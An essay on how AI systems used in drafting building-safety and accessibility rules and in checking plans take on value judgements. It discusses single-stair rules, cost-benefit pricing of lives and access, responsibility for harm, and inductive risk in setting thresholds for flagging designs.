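# AI systems in building safety and accessibility regulation: value judgements and responsibility for harm

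## How building rules are made and applied, and where AI is used

A building code is the set of legally binding minimum requirements for the design and construction of buildings, such as how long a wall must hold back a fire, how wide a door must be, and how many stairs must lead out. An accessibility requirement is a legal requirement that disabled people be able to enter and use a building or service. Both cost money, and somebody has to decide how much safety and access is enough. Fire statistics and cost estimates inform that decision, but evidence alone cannot settle it because it is a value judgement, meaning a choice about what matters and how much.

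AI systems now do some of this work, such as comparing building plans with the code. Officials have also begun to use language models (AI systems trained on text that answer written instructions, such as Gemini, ChatGPT or Claude) to draft regulations and identify old ones for repeal. The step an AI system takes over has a large effect on whether it makes a value judgement and on who is responsible if a building burns or is inaccessible to someone. The rule on how many exit stairs an apartment building needs is a convenient example for following these steps, because American officials are now rewriting it.

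### From model code to occupied building

Most American building law starts as a privately published model code. The International Code Council (ICC), a nonprofit association, publishes the International Building Code, which has no legal force until a government adopts it. Under the 2024 edition, an apartment building of up to three stories may have a single exit stair if each floor has at most four dwellings. A fourth story normally requires a second stair.

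Anyone can propose a change to the International Code Council (ICC) codes. According to the *ICC Code Development Process*, a committee votes on each proposal at two hearings, with public comments in between. Government regulators then vote, first in person and later online, and the ICC's board confirms the combined count. *The Code Development Process*, also from the ICC, requires public safety officials to hold a third of the committee seats and committees to consider what each change would cost. Designers, building owners, insurers, builders and manufacturers can hold other seats.

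The stair proposal originally asked for six stories. In *E24-24* (2026), its proponents, Smith, Brody and Acorn, cited cities such as Seattle and New York that already allow buildings of this kind. The committees' version limits the buildings to four stories and 4,000 square feet of floor area per story, requires smoke detectors in the common spaces, and bans electrical outlets in the stairway. Governmental members voted 86 to 34 for it in April 2026 (Maser, *Middle Housing*, 2026), and it also passed the preliminary online count. A validation committee has since found that the voting on the whole cycle of more than 2,300 changes was in order, according to Building Safety Journal's *2024-2026 Group A and B Final Action Results Now Available* (2026).

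Regulators cast the deciding votes, but only on what proponents and committees put in front of them. The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), a trade body, had members on most of the committees. Its *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) reports an 85% success rate on proposals affecting housing. That figure doesn't measure influence very well, since some of the proposals NAHB opposed might have failed anyway. NAHB also lost on some large proposals, including one to extend flood-resistant design to the 500-year floodplain. Objectors can appeal, but according to Building Safety Journal the appeals board reviews only process and procedure, so they can't appeal there on the ground that a rule sets too low a value on safety.

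Governments then adopt the model code, or don't. Sixteen states have no statewide building code, as the broadcaster IPM reported in *States are changing fire codes to make housing cheaper* (2026), so a state such as Colorado has to work through its local governments. Washington State has a building code council that adopts one code for the whole state. In 2023 its legislators ordered that council, in the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.27.115*, to convene a technical group and have it recommend changes that would allow one stairway in apartment buildings of up to six stories. (Supporters of single stairs want cheaper housing on small lots; critics worry about losing the second way out.)

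The technical group had a local precedent in Seattle, which has had a version of the single-exit rule since 1977. Developers there were building on many small lots, and two stairs took up a large part of each floor. The city relied on its fire department's quick response and a dependable water supply, according to the group's draft, the Washington State Building Code Council's *Single Exit Provisions for Multifamily up to 6 stories* (2026). The council voted on March 20, 2026 to prepare the text for formal rulemaking, according to its *SBCC Council Meeting Minutes* (2026). It filed the proposed rule in May and held public hearings in June. It planned to adopt the rule on August 28, and the code would take effect on May 3, 2027.

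That filing, the Washington State Building Code Council's *WSR 26-10-068* (2026), also adopts the 2024 International Building Code into state law "by reference", apart from listed exceptions. The council acknowledged that the new edition contains significant changes with economic impact, but left them out of its analysis of what the rule would cost businesses, because state law exempts changes that come from the model code. A value judgement made at an ICC hearing can therefore become law in Washington without appearing in that analysis. The council does sometimes oppose model-code changes. In the same filing, it proposed to reverse one that would have put every hospital and nursing home in the highest structural risk category, and gave the cost as its reason.

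Minnesota's legislature asked for a study first. In *Minnesota Single-Exit Stairway Apartment Building Study*, the engineers Baldassarra, Ozog and colleagues (2025) reviewed fire data and assessed the risk of different building layouts and fire-protection systems. They declined to define an acceptable level of risk or propose code language, and left both to the state's policymakers. The engineers made clear what their evidence could not settle, which is a useful comparison when the adviser is an AI system.

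In Washington, cities may amend the state code as long as they don't go below its minimum, though some amendments for housing need the state council's approval, as the Washington State Legislature's *SSB 5491 Senate Bill Report* explains. Cities and counties also enforce the code.

If a developer wants to build under Washington's single-stair rules, an architect submits drawings, and city staff check the design against the code before the city issues a permit. This check is called plan review. Under the February 2026 draft, one stair may serve at most 20 dwellings on five floors, in a building of no more than six stories, with sprinklers throughout and fans that keep smoke out of an interior stairway. Reviewers count the dwellings and measure the distances. The building official, the public officer with legal authority to approve or refuse a design, grants or denies the permit. The fire chief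 must also attest in writing that the department can rescue people from the top story by aerial ladder.

After the permit is issued, inspectors check the work in stages, before builders cover it up. They look at the foundation before the concrete goes in and at the framing before the insulation hides it, according to the City of Seattle's *Construction Inspections*. The Seattle Fire Department separately checks that alarms and sprinklers work, according to *The SFD Engineering Inspection Process for New and Remodeled Buildings* (2025). The Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections must issue a certificate of occupancy before people can use most new buildings in the city. Washington's draft also authorizes yearly fire inspections of single-stair buildings after tenants move in.

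### Accessibility requirements

Some accessibility requirements are in the building code, so they go through the same process and the same officials check them. Others come from civil-rights law, which is enforced differently. In the United States, the Department of Justice issues design standards under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, with dimensions for things like ramps and doorways. New buildings open to the public must meet those standards. In existing ones, businesses must remove barriers where doing so is "readily achievable", meaning possible without much difficulty or expense. City building officials enforce their local code, not the Act, so a design can pass plan review and still break federal law. A disabled person who cannot get in may then sue, as may the Department of Justice. Britain has a similar split. Building control bodies in England check new buildings against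 the access requirements in the Building Regulations, while the Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make "reasonable adjustments" for disabled people, who can take a provider to court for failing to do so. Building rules can also refer to the civil-rights standards. The Washington State Legislature's *An Act Relating to elevator standards in smaller apartment buildings* (2026), which the governor signed in March 2026, requires the code council to write standards allowing small apartment buildings to install elevators just large enough to meet the federal accessibility minimum.

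### Fixed numbers and open-ended requirements

Washington's draft allows no more than 20 feet between an apartment door and the exit stairway. Anyone with the drawings and a scale can check that, and two reviewers should get the same answer. The draft also lets a designer use natural ventilation instead of fans to keep smoke out of an elevator shaft, "where approved by the building official" and where it would prevent smoke from building up. No measurement can settle whether a particular design qualifies, so someone has to look at the building and decide how much certainty is enough. This is an open-ended requirement, meaning one that needs judgement in each case. "Readily achievable" is another example.

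The technical group made a value judgement when it fixed the number at 20 feet rather than 15 or 40, and a reviewer with a scale applies that choice without making it again. In the ventilation clause, the group left part of the judgement to whoever reviews the plans. If an AI system reviews them, that part may pass to the system or to whoever configured it.

The two are harder to separate in practice than in theory, even when a rule sets a number, such as a limit on stories. The Maryland Department of Labor, in *Building Code Requirements for Single–Staircase Buildings Study* (2026), found that some local governments and other interested parties read the state's fire code as already allowing six-story buildings with one staircase if they use a certain alternative design. In response, the department suggested legislation to clarify its authority to set such standards.

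### Four degrees of delegation

Delegation here means giving an AI system part of a decision. The smallest part is advising, where the system offers information that a person is free to ignore. In drafting, the system writes the text of a rule, which a person then edits or adopts unchanged. In checking, it compares a design with the code as a step in the official process. In deciding, its output takes legal effect without a person approving it. These levels are ordered by how much the person still has to do, not by how much is at stake, since drafting a national regulation could easily matter more than deciding on a permit for one garage.

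Toronto's tool advises people before they apply for a permit. Homeowners, designers and contractors can upload their plans to CivCheck, a third-party website, where an AI system looks for missing documents and possible conflicts with zoning rules or the Ontario Building Code. It labels each item "likely compliant", "needs attention" or "not compliant". Using the tool is voluntary, and the pilot covers only houses with one or two dwellings and their outbuildings. According to the City of Toronto, staff review every application in full and "make all final decisions", whether or not the applicant used the tool. The city also says the tool does not interpret requirements independently. That is plausible when the tool checks for a missing form, but less so when a requirement calls for judgement, because labelling a plan "not compliant" then involves interpreting the requirement.

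Kingston, also in Ontario, has gone a step further by using AI to check applications. City staff themselves run the software, Archistar AI PreCheck, on submitted applications. The City of Kingston's *City to launch innovative platform to enhance review processes* gives starting dates of August 31, 2026 for low-rise houses and October 31 for row houses, stacked townhouses and multiplexes. The city planned to use AI only at intake, and staff "make final determinations" on every application.

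Toronto and Kingston both keep approval with their staff, as cities that use AI plan review generally do. But their promises cover only approval, and an AI system can influence a building's design before that stage. In Toronto, an applicant may redraw a plan because the tool flagged it, and officials may never learn of the first version. Kingston's applicants get a report of the changes they need to make, and many will presumably just make them.

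AI drafting has gone furthest in the US federal government, where departments have used language models to help write rules. Neither Ontario city has delegated permit decisions to AI, which would mean, for example, letting a system issue a permit itself whenever every check passed.

### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose a fire in a six-story building with one stairway kills a tenant on the top floor. People will ask who was responsible, and they can mean several things by "responsible".

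They may be asking who caused the death. A neighbor left a pan on the stove, and the stairway filled with smoke because the fans had lost power. A person can cause a death without being at fault. The neighbor, for example, may have fainted.

They may be asking who had the duty to prevent it. The owner had to maintain the fans, the building official had to refuse a design that broke the code, and the fire chief had stated in writing that the department could reach the top floor. These duties existed before the fire, and somebody may still die even when a person carries one out perfectly.

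Blame falls only on a person who should have acted differently and could have, such as an electrician who knew that a building's fans had no standby power and signed the work off anyway.

Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to the people it affects, and liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. A person or organization can have either duty without being to blame. An official who did nothing wrong may still have to tell a victim's family why the city allowed the building to have only one stair, and an insurer pays for a fire it had no part in starting.

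If an AI system passed drawings that put the dead tenant's door 30 feet from the stairway, ten feet over the limit, and a busy reviewer then approved them, the system's output is plausibly among the causes of the death. But the software had no legal duty and has no money to pay with, and it is not obvious what blaming it would mean. A promise that staff make all final decisions implies that the reviewer had a duty to check, but it doesn't settle whether the reviewer deserves blame for trusting the software, or whether the city, the vendor or the architect should pay the family.

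## How a rule sets a price on safety and access

A second stairway costs money whether or not there is ever a fire, and it slightly reduces the chance that somebody dies. To compare the cost with the benefit, US federal agencies convert the reduction in risk into dollars using a value of a statistical life, the amount an agency counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, in force since March 2026. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it as prices and real incomes rise.

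The figure comes from what many people would each pay to avoid a small risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. Economists mostly estimate these sums from the extra wages employers have to pay for dangerous jobs.

The benefit of a safety rule is then a multiplication:

expected benefit = yearly cut in each person's risk × people × years × value of a statistical life

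An agency deciding how strict to make a rule can compare the costs and benefits of each option, starting with the least strict, and stop when the next stricter option would add more costs than benefits.

### The second stair as a calculation

An apartment building with one stairway and 40 residents accumulates 2,000 occupant-years over 50 years. The Pew Charitable Trusts (Pew), a nonprofit research and advocacy organization, found about five fire deaths per million occupant-years in New York City's modern single-stair buildings. At that rate, the expected number of fire deaths over the 50 years is 0.01, or roughly a one-in-a-hundred chance that a fire kills someone in the building. If a second stairway eliminated that risk, it would be worth $142,000, at $14.2 million per death prevented.

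Contractors and cost estimators quoted Pew between $190,000 and $380,000 for a second stairway in a six-story building in the southeastern United States. That is 6% to 13% of the cost of constructing a small building of that height. The quotes exclude the rent an owner loses on the floor space the stairway takes up. So the second stairway fails a cost-benefit test, even if we generously assume that it saves everyone.

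Break-even analysis reverses this calculation to find how large a benefit would justify the cost. At $14.2 million per death prevented, the stairway would have to prevent between 0.013 and 0.027 deaths to break even, which is more than the number expected in the building. The method is most useful when an analyst can't estimate a benefit but can say whether it is likely to be above or below a threshold.

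Most analysts also discount benefits, giving less weight to those that arrive later. They divide the benefit in year t by (1 + d)^t, where d is the discount rate. Over 50 years, the example's benefit of $2,840 a year is worth a total of $89,000 at a rate of 2%, $73,000 at 3% and $39,000 at 7%. Preventing a death in the fiftieth year is valued at $5.3 million at 2% and about $480,000 at 7%.

The US government has used all three rates recently. Federal guidance from 2003 set 3% and 7%, and the Biden administration replaced them with 2% in 2023, according to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The White House budget office rescinded the new version in February 2025 and brought back the old one, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. The White House office that reviews regulations now uses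 7% to keep its accounts of what deregulation saves, according to OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. On the federal method, then, the stairway in the example lost somewhere between a fifth and more than half of its value in a month when nothing about fires had changed. (The guidance binds federal agencies. States and the International Code Council can ignore it.)

The table starts from the undiscounted $142,000 and changes one thing at a time.

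| Change | Most the second stair could be worth | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Discount at 2% | $89,000 | Mostly a value judgement |
| Discount at 7% | $39,000 | Mostly a value judgement |
| The second stair prevents only half the deaths | $71,000 | Evidence |
| The true death rate is 14 per million | $398,000 | Evidence |
| Ten residents are slow on stairs and face triple the risk | $213,000 | Evidence |
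| The deaths of those ten residents count double | $178,000 | A value judgement |

The cost is a factual matter too. If a builder could add a second stair for $100,000, the requirement would pass the test without discounting and fail it at 2%, so the choice of discount rate would decide the outcome. That choice is mostly a value judgement, although the 7% rate began as an estimate of what private investment earns, which is a fact about markets. Whether to discount a death in 2070 at the same rate as a bond is a value judgement, and somebody has to choose the rate even if a language model does the rest of the calculation.

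### How good the death rate is

Pew published its count in 2025 with the Center for Building in North America, a nonprofit that campaigns for rules that make construction cheaper. The researchers gathered 347 fatal residential fires in New York between November 2012 and March 2024 from federal databases and local news, and matched the addresses to property records. City records don't list stairways, so they inferred the number in each building from its age, height and floor area. They identified 4,440 buildings of four to six stories with sprinklers and one stair. Fires killed three people in these buildings over 617,801 occupant-years, and 465 people in the rest of the city's housing over about 102 million occupant-years. Both rates round to five deaths per million occupant-years.

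The researchers concluded that a second stairway would have saved none of the three. One was a 73-year-old woman in a ground-floor apartment. The others were a couple aged 75 and 81 on the fourth floor of a building illegally divided from three dwellings into five. There was a space heater on an extension cord and a candle by the bed.

Three deaths are so few that the true rate could be anywhere from about one to 14 per million at the usual 95% level, which is why 14 appears in the table. Seeing no deaths that a second stair would have prevented is stronger evidence, but it only rules out rates of such deaths above roughly five per million. So the $142,000 is closer to a cautious upper limit on what the stair is worth than to the wild overestimate it looked like. Even that limit treats deaths as independent, and a fire that fills the only stairway with smoke can kill several people at once.

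A bigger problem is that Pew compared modern single-stair buildings with all of New York's other housing, most of which is old. A code council deciding whether to require a second stair needs a comparison with modern two-stair buildings. *States weigh housing cost cuts against fire safety concerns* (Sequeira, 2026) quotes Pew's housing policy director, Alex Horowitz, as saying that modern apartment buildings are "much, much, much safer than other housing". If so, modern single-stair buildings should have a lower death rate than other housing, and Pew found about the same rate. With only three deaths, that could easily be chance, but the equal rates are still weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

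The same problem affects the Pew Charitable Trusts' best argument against strict rules. Code changes do nothing for existing buildings, so a requirement that stops new ones from being built leaves people living in older, riskier ones. Pew calls this a "paradoxical effect". It is plausible, and Baldassarra and colleagues report that the death rate in single-family homes is about six times that in apartment buildings built in 2000 or later. But Pew's New York count doesn't show that people who moved into single-stair buildings became any safer.

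### Minnesota's event tree

Baldassarra and colleagues, the engineers who studied the question for Minnesota, estimated the average number of "impacted occupants" per fire rather than the number of deaths. These were people who had not got out when smoke blocked the way or who had never heard an alarm. The engineers assumed that a fire had started and drew an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a protection can work or fail. The branches covered whether the sprinklers flowed and controlled the fire, whether the alarm sounded, and whether the apartment door and the stair door were shut. They gave each branch a probability, mostly from 20 years of Minnesota fire reports, and each path ended in a number of impacted occupants. To get the average, the engineers multiplied that number by the probabilities along its path, then added up the results for all the paths.

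They compared four buildings, two of which the code already allows.

| Building | Stairways | Residents | Impacted occupants per apartment fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight levels, already legal | 2 | 1,632 | 110 |
| Four levels, already legal | 1 | 80 | 5.1 |
| Eight levels, 6,000 sq ft each, proposed | 1 | 240 | 15.9 |
| Eight levels, 4,000 sq ft each, proposed | 1 | 160 | 10.5 |

Almost 97% of the risk in every building came from fires in which no water flowed from the sprinklers, which happened in about 12% of the fires big enough to need them. The flow of water also triggers the building's alarm, so without it nobody outside the burning apartment gets a warning. The number of stairways mattered only when the sprinklers had failed to control the fire and both the apartment door and the stair door were open.

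Whether the proposed buildings are safe enough depends on which legal building they have to match. They look excellent compared with the big two-stair block, but they are two or three times worse than the four-level building. The share of residents affected is nearly the same in all four buildings, at 6% or 7%. The state had asked for designs at least as safe as other housing the code allows, which doesn't determine which building to use as the benchmark. The engineers made a fairly well hidden value judgement when they chose the four-level building, the more demanding benchmark.

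The recommended ways to meet the benchmark were to install smoke detectors in the corridors, at about $12,000 for the larger proposed building, or to improve maintenance so that sprinklers flow 96% of the time instead of 88%. A second stairway in the same building would cost $350,000.

The second stair fails largely because it would help so few people, not simply because of its cost. The larger building holds 240 people, so at New York's death rate, preventing every fire death there for 50 years would be worth $852,000 before discounting, well above the cost of the stair. But the engineers estimated that scissor stairs, two stairways wound around each other in one shaft, would cost $98,000 and reduce the risk by about 2% at most, partly because a short corridor fills with smoke before anyone reaches either exit. They also doubted that the fans Washington's draft requires to keep smoke out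 of interior stairways would help much once the sprinklers had failed.

The Minnesota figures can't confirm Pew's because they cover different harms. The engineers left out people close to the fire, reasoning that no code can protect them, but all three New York deaths in Pew's figures appear to have happened in the apartment where the fire began. The engineers also generally assumed that no fire crew came.

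### What the fire services say

Firefighters have mostly opposed taller single-stair buildings, sometimes successfully. Connecticut passed a law in 2024 to allow single-stair buildings of four stories, but after fire officials objected, the state repealed it before it took effect, according to The Commercial Record's *Single-Stair Code Repeal Deals Blow to Missing Middle Housing, Advocates Say* (2026). California's fire marshal concluded early in 2026 that sprinklers and smoke detectors "do not fully substitute" for a second stairwell. In September, Chicago's firefighters' union objected to a proposal to allow five stories, according to Firehouse's *Chicago Fire Union Raises Concerns Over Single-Stairwell Buildings* (2026).

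Firefighters are mainly concerned about what happens after the crew arrives. "When we take over the stairwell, occupant egress effectively stops," Sean DeCrane of the International Association of Fire Fighters told Sequeira. He said residents often ignore an alarm until they smell smoke, so firefighters would then have to bring them out of a burning building.

One reply is that two stairways don't reliably solve this. Pew quotes Vincent Dunn, a retired deputy chief of the New York fire department, who wrote that dividing stairways between hoses and evacuees is "easier said than done", because residents don't know which stairway to use without a public-address system, and buildings below high-rise height aren't required to have one. The Minnesota engineers also modeled residents coming down while firefighters went up, and found that this added 1.5 to 2.5 minutes to the evacuation, which they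 judged not to be significant. But their model had no hoses in the stairway, and a hose full of water is a large part of DeCrane's objection, so I don't think the modeling answers it.

The union's example is a fire on May 4, 2026, in a six-story building in Inwood, Manhattan. It started in the first-floor hallway and spread up the only stairway to the roof, killing three people, according to Our Town Downtown's *Fire Kills Three, Critically Injures Five in Inwood*. Crews had to take hoses up the two fire escapes while residents were coming down them. The fire commissioner called the building "non-fireproofed" and said that apartments with closed doors were affected very little.

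This was almost certainly an old building, since New York banned fire escapes in new construction in 1968. Supporters of single stairs can fairly say that nobody proposes to build more like it. Pete Harrison of the Regional Plan Association and the Connecticut home builders had both made a similar point before the fire. The builders argued that a building's age predicts fire deaths better than its stairs do. Still, the fire shows the danger of a single stair when other protections are missing, and the Minnesota figures suggest that sprinklers are effectively missing more often than one would like.

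Dutch evidence gives the firefighters some support. Engineers in the Netherlands found that residents of single-stair buildings died in fires at about the average rate, but that fire crews had to rescue them more often. A calculation that counts only deaths leaves out the burden of those rescues on residents and crews. The Dutch government didn't want to depend on rescue or ban cheap housing, so it commissioned a study of other measures. The study found that self-closing apartment doors were the most cost-effective, cutting the risk of needing rescue by up to 76%.

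### Whose deaths count, and for how much

The four people whose deaths Pew found in modern single-stair buildings in New York and Seattle were aged 73 to 81. If older residents face a higher risk, the formula should include that risk, with its size estimated from evidence. Whether their deaths should count for more or less is a separate value judgement.

US agencies have tried valuing some people's lives both below and above the standard figure. The Environmental Protection Agency used a lower value for people over 65 in a 2003 analysis, and agencies stopped doing so after an outcry. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that valued a child's life at about $26 million, twice an adult's, in some of its calculations. It withdrew the guidance in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The commission objected that the doubling rested on a handful of surveys, made a person's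 value halve on their eighteenth birthday, and looked like a way of inflating benefits to justify rules. It added that it could still give children priority openly, as a matter of policy. That approach seems right to me for disabled residents too, because a weight inside a formula is hard for anyone outside the agency to see, let alone dispute. Using one figure for everybody is more popular, but it is also a value judgement.

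A resident who can't use stairs may benefit more from an elevator than from a second stairway. Elevators in the United States and Canada start at around $150,000, according to research by the Center for Building in North America that Sequeira cites. The money for one extra stairway could therefore pay for a basic elevator, which would let that resident live on the fifth floor. Death rates can't settle whether this access matters more than any safety a second stairway adds.

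### Pricing access

No figure like the $14.2 million exists for getting through a door or using a toilet without help. The US Department of Justice faced this problem when it revised its accessibility standards in 2010. The new standards required a larger clear floor space around the toilet in single-user toilet rooms, so that a wheelchair user could pull up beside it and slide across. The department could put a dollar value on some of the benefits, such as time saved, but not on safety, independence, or the avoidance of stigma and humiliation. The benefits it could price came to much less than the cost.

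The department therefore did a break-even analysis. For rooms with doors that open outward, the requirement's costs exceeded its priced benefits by $32.6 million a year, and the department expected disabled people to use the improved rooms 677 million times a year. The requirement would break even if they valued the unpriced benefits at just under five cents a visit. Rooms with doors that open inward cost more to change and would serve fewer people. The shortfall for these rooms was $19.14 million a year over 8.7 million visits, or about $2.20 a visit. The department judged that five cents was far too low a value for the unpriced benefits, and that wheelchair users would value them at about $2.20 a visit, or probably more.

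The second judgement is much shakier than the first. Five cents is so small that almost nobody would dispute it, but the department had no survey to show that dignity is worth $2.20. It relied on what it called its experience and informed judgment. I think the exercise was still worth doing, because it is hard to judge whether a requirement is worth $19 million a year, but a wheelchair user can say whether it is worth $2.20 not to need another person's help on the toilet.

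Other access rules cap the cost without an estimate of the benefit. When an owner alters a main area of an existing building, such as a shop floor, the Americans with Disabilities Act also requires an accessible route to that area, and accessible toilets, telephones and drinking fountains serving it, unless the extra cost would be "disproportionate". Congress left the attorney general to define that term, and the Justice Department set the limit at 20% of the cost of the alteration. If full access would cost more than that, the owner must still spend up to the limit, starting with the entrance. Owners can't avoid this duty by splitting the work into small jobs, because the department adds up the alterations of the previous three years.

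The 20% limit turned an open-ended requirement into a fixed number, which made it much easier to check. It also has odd effects. An owner who spends $500,000 on a restaurant's dining room may have to spend $100,000 on the way in, and an owner who spends $30,000 on an identical one only has to spend $6,000, which might not pay for a ramp. The customer in the wheelchair is no less excluded from the second restaurant. (The owner still has the separate duty to remove barriers where that is readily achievable.)

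### Whether to do the sum at all

Some people object to putting a price on safety at all. Jeff Cooling, an electrician and state representative in Iowa, opposed a 2026 law that dropped some electrical safety requirements and would save about $850 on an average new house. "It's not the world that we want to live in," Cooling told Sequeira, "where we try to balance safety" against small savings. But Cooling was also comparing cost and benefit when he called the $850 "a rounding error". At $14.2 million a life, the requirements would be worth their cost if they prevented one death for every 16,700 houses. It would be useful to know whether they do.

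The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations when the toilet rule was issued, defends cost-benefit analysis in *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018). Sunstein argues that people overreact to vivid disasters and ignore quieter risks, and that counting the consequences corrects for this. It also gives weight to the trade-offs people make for themselves. Suppose the 40 residents in the stairway example live in 20 apartments. Each household would pay between $190 and $380 a year, leaving out interest, for a second stair that removes at most a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance that one of its two members dies in a fire. If they would rather have the money, a rule that makes them buy the stair may not make them better off. The argument is weaker where the people at risk aren't the ones paying, as with firefighters.

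Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, disagree in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that a "statistical" life is always somebody's actual life, and that the extra pay people accept for a small risk at work doesn't determine what a government may let happen to them. They object that discounting makes future deaths look trivial, that adding everything up hides who gets hurt, and that benefits without a price tend to be left out of the decision. The toilet rule illustrates the last problem, since it would have failed if only its priced benefits had counted.

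The usual answer is that a council that refuses to name a price still sets one. If it requires a $350,000 stairway to prevent at most 0.01 deaths, it is spending at least $35 million per death prevented. I think this is a good reason to do the arithmetic, but a much weaker reason to base the decision on it alone. A council might have good reasons to spend that much, but it ought to know the figure when it decides.

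British workplace safety law deliberately favours safety over cost. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer may therefore refuse a precaution only if its cost exceeds its benefit by some multiple, which grows with the danger. The test makes the preference for safety explicit, but somebody still has to choose the multiple, because the regulator has not set one. With a multiple of three, the stairway in the example would justify spending up to $426,000 undiscounted, enough for any of Pew's quotes, or $219,000 at a 3% discount rate, enough only for the cheaper ones. Britain also starts from a much lower value for preventing a death, about £2 million, so a multiple of about five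 would only bring it level with the United States.

American model codes mostly leave all of this out. The International Code Council's codes specify no acceptable level of risk to compare the cost of a change with. Baldassarra and colleagues think this is partly why committees tend to add new requirements to old ones, and they found little analysis of how well two-stair buildings perform in fires. Pew's researchers looked for American research on second exits in apartment buildings and found none. They traced the requirement to an 1860 tenement fire in New York that killed ten people, after which the city began to require a second way out. European governments generally banned the most flammable materials instead. The National Fire Protection Association, which publishes a rival model code, raised its own single-stair limit from three stories to four in 1991. Pew could not establish why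 it chose four, but four stories is also the limit for a cheaper type of sprinkler system.

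## Whether an AI system can avoid taking sides

Even if a city treats all these judgements as settled and uses software only to apply the resulting rules, someone has to decide how likely a design must be to comply before the software passes it, because software reads drawings imperfectly. Washington, for example, limits the distance between an apartment door and the exit stair to 20 feet. If a scan is blurred or a dimension is missing, the software's best estimate may be 19 feet when the true distance might be 21.

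### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk, the risk of acting on a wrong conclusion. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because of it, scientists have to make value judgements even when they are only doing science. Part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should be much more certain that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

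Rudner set aside some weaker arguments for the same conclusion, such as that scientists choose which problems to study, or that they have human prejudices. A critic can answer that the choice of problem comes before the science, and that good scientists try to keep their prejudices out of it. Neither answer works against the argument from inductive risk, because even a scientist with no prejudices has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Statisticians often choose a 5% significance level, though nothing in the data requires it, and so accept a false alarm in one of every 20 tests where there is nothing to find.

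The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extended the argument to decisions that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In research on whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumors. Counting borderline slides as cancerous raises the risk of a false alarm, while counting them as healthy raises the risk of missing a real danger.

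People who build AI systems face the same choice when they label old building plans as compliant or not to train a system. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) applies inductive risk to training data and concludes that a developer can't determine from accuracy alone how much each type of error matters. A city runs a similar risk when it concludes from a system's test scores that the system is good enough to use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest in which models predicted people's life outcomes badly. If governments wrongly conclude from the scores that such outcomes are unpredictable, they may give up on policies that would have helped people. If they wrongly conclude that the outcomes are predictable, they may waste public money on algorithms that fail the people they were meant to help.

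### Leaving the decision to someone else

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted much of Rudner's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each one is and leave the value judgements to whoever has to act.

Jeffrey's example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. A physician wants it for children and a veterinarian wants it for pet monkeys. If the laboratory declares the batch safe or unsafe, it may serve one of them badly, because giving the vaccine to children requires more certainty than giving it to monkeys. If it reports a probability, each can decide according to what is at stake. Similarly, an AI system might report a 3% chance that an exit door is too narrow. An official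 could reasonably ask for another check if the building is a nursing home but accept the door if it is a small warehouse.

Software is better suited than people to assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Jeffrey admitted that his proposal for scientists to do this had great practical difficulties and didn't resemble ordinary science, since physics textbooks state laws without saying how probable they are. A checking system can assign a probability to every item on every drawing with very little computation.

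Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 3% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 3%, which again raises the question of how sure is sure enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious ones. Software changes this exchange a little because a program can output "3%" without accepting any hypothesis, but the people who released it still had to decide that its numbers were reliable enough to publish.

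A more practical objection is that decision-makers rarely want raw probabilities. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, partly by looking at how they have to communicate their results. Toronto's plan-checking tool, for example, uses three labels. However the tool works internally, somebody had to decide how much doubt moves an item from one label to the next. The vendor wouldn't solve this problem by disclosing the probabilities, because a reviewer with 400 items to check would find 400 probabilities much less useful than three labels.

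Steele also appeals to the difference between private and public decisions. In Jeffrey's other example, a skater wondering whether the ice on a lake is thick enough bears the risk personally. A building official who accepts a 3% chance of a bad exit door risks other people's lives, so the official's own tolerance for risk isn't the right one to apply.

The wording matters too, especially if another language model reads the probabilities and writes the advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested whether models' advice changes when a question describes the same odds as a chance of loss instead of a chance of gain. The answers differed 7% of the time when the researchers repeated a question in the same words, and 34% of the time when they switched between gain and loss. The effect was largest in GPT-4o-mini and smallest in Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in between. A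 model may therefore give different advice when told that a design is "97% likely to comply" than when told that it is "3% likely to break the code".

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose that a system does report accurate probabilities, and that a city has to turn them into flags. Let p be the probability that a design violates the code. If the system flags the design, there is a chance of 1 − p that the flag is unnecessary, which wastes the time of the applicant and a reviewer. If it passes the design, there is a chance of p that it has missed a violation. Call the costs of these two errors C_flag and C_miss. The expected cost of passing the design is higher when

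p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_flag

and rearranging this gives the rule for when to flag:

p > C_flag / (C_flag + C_miss)

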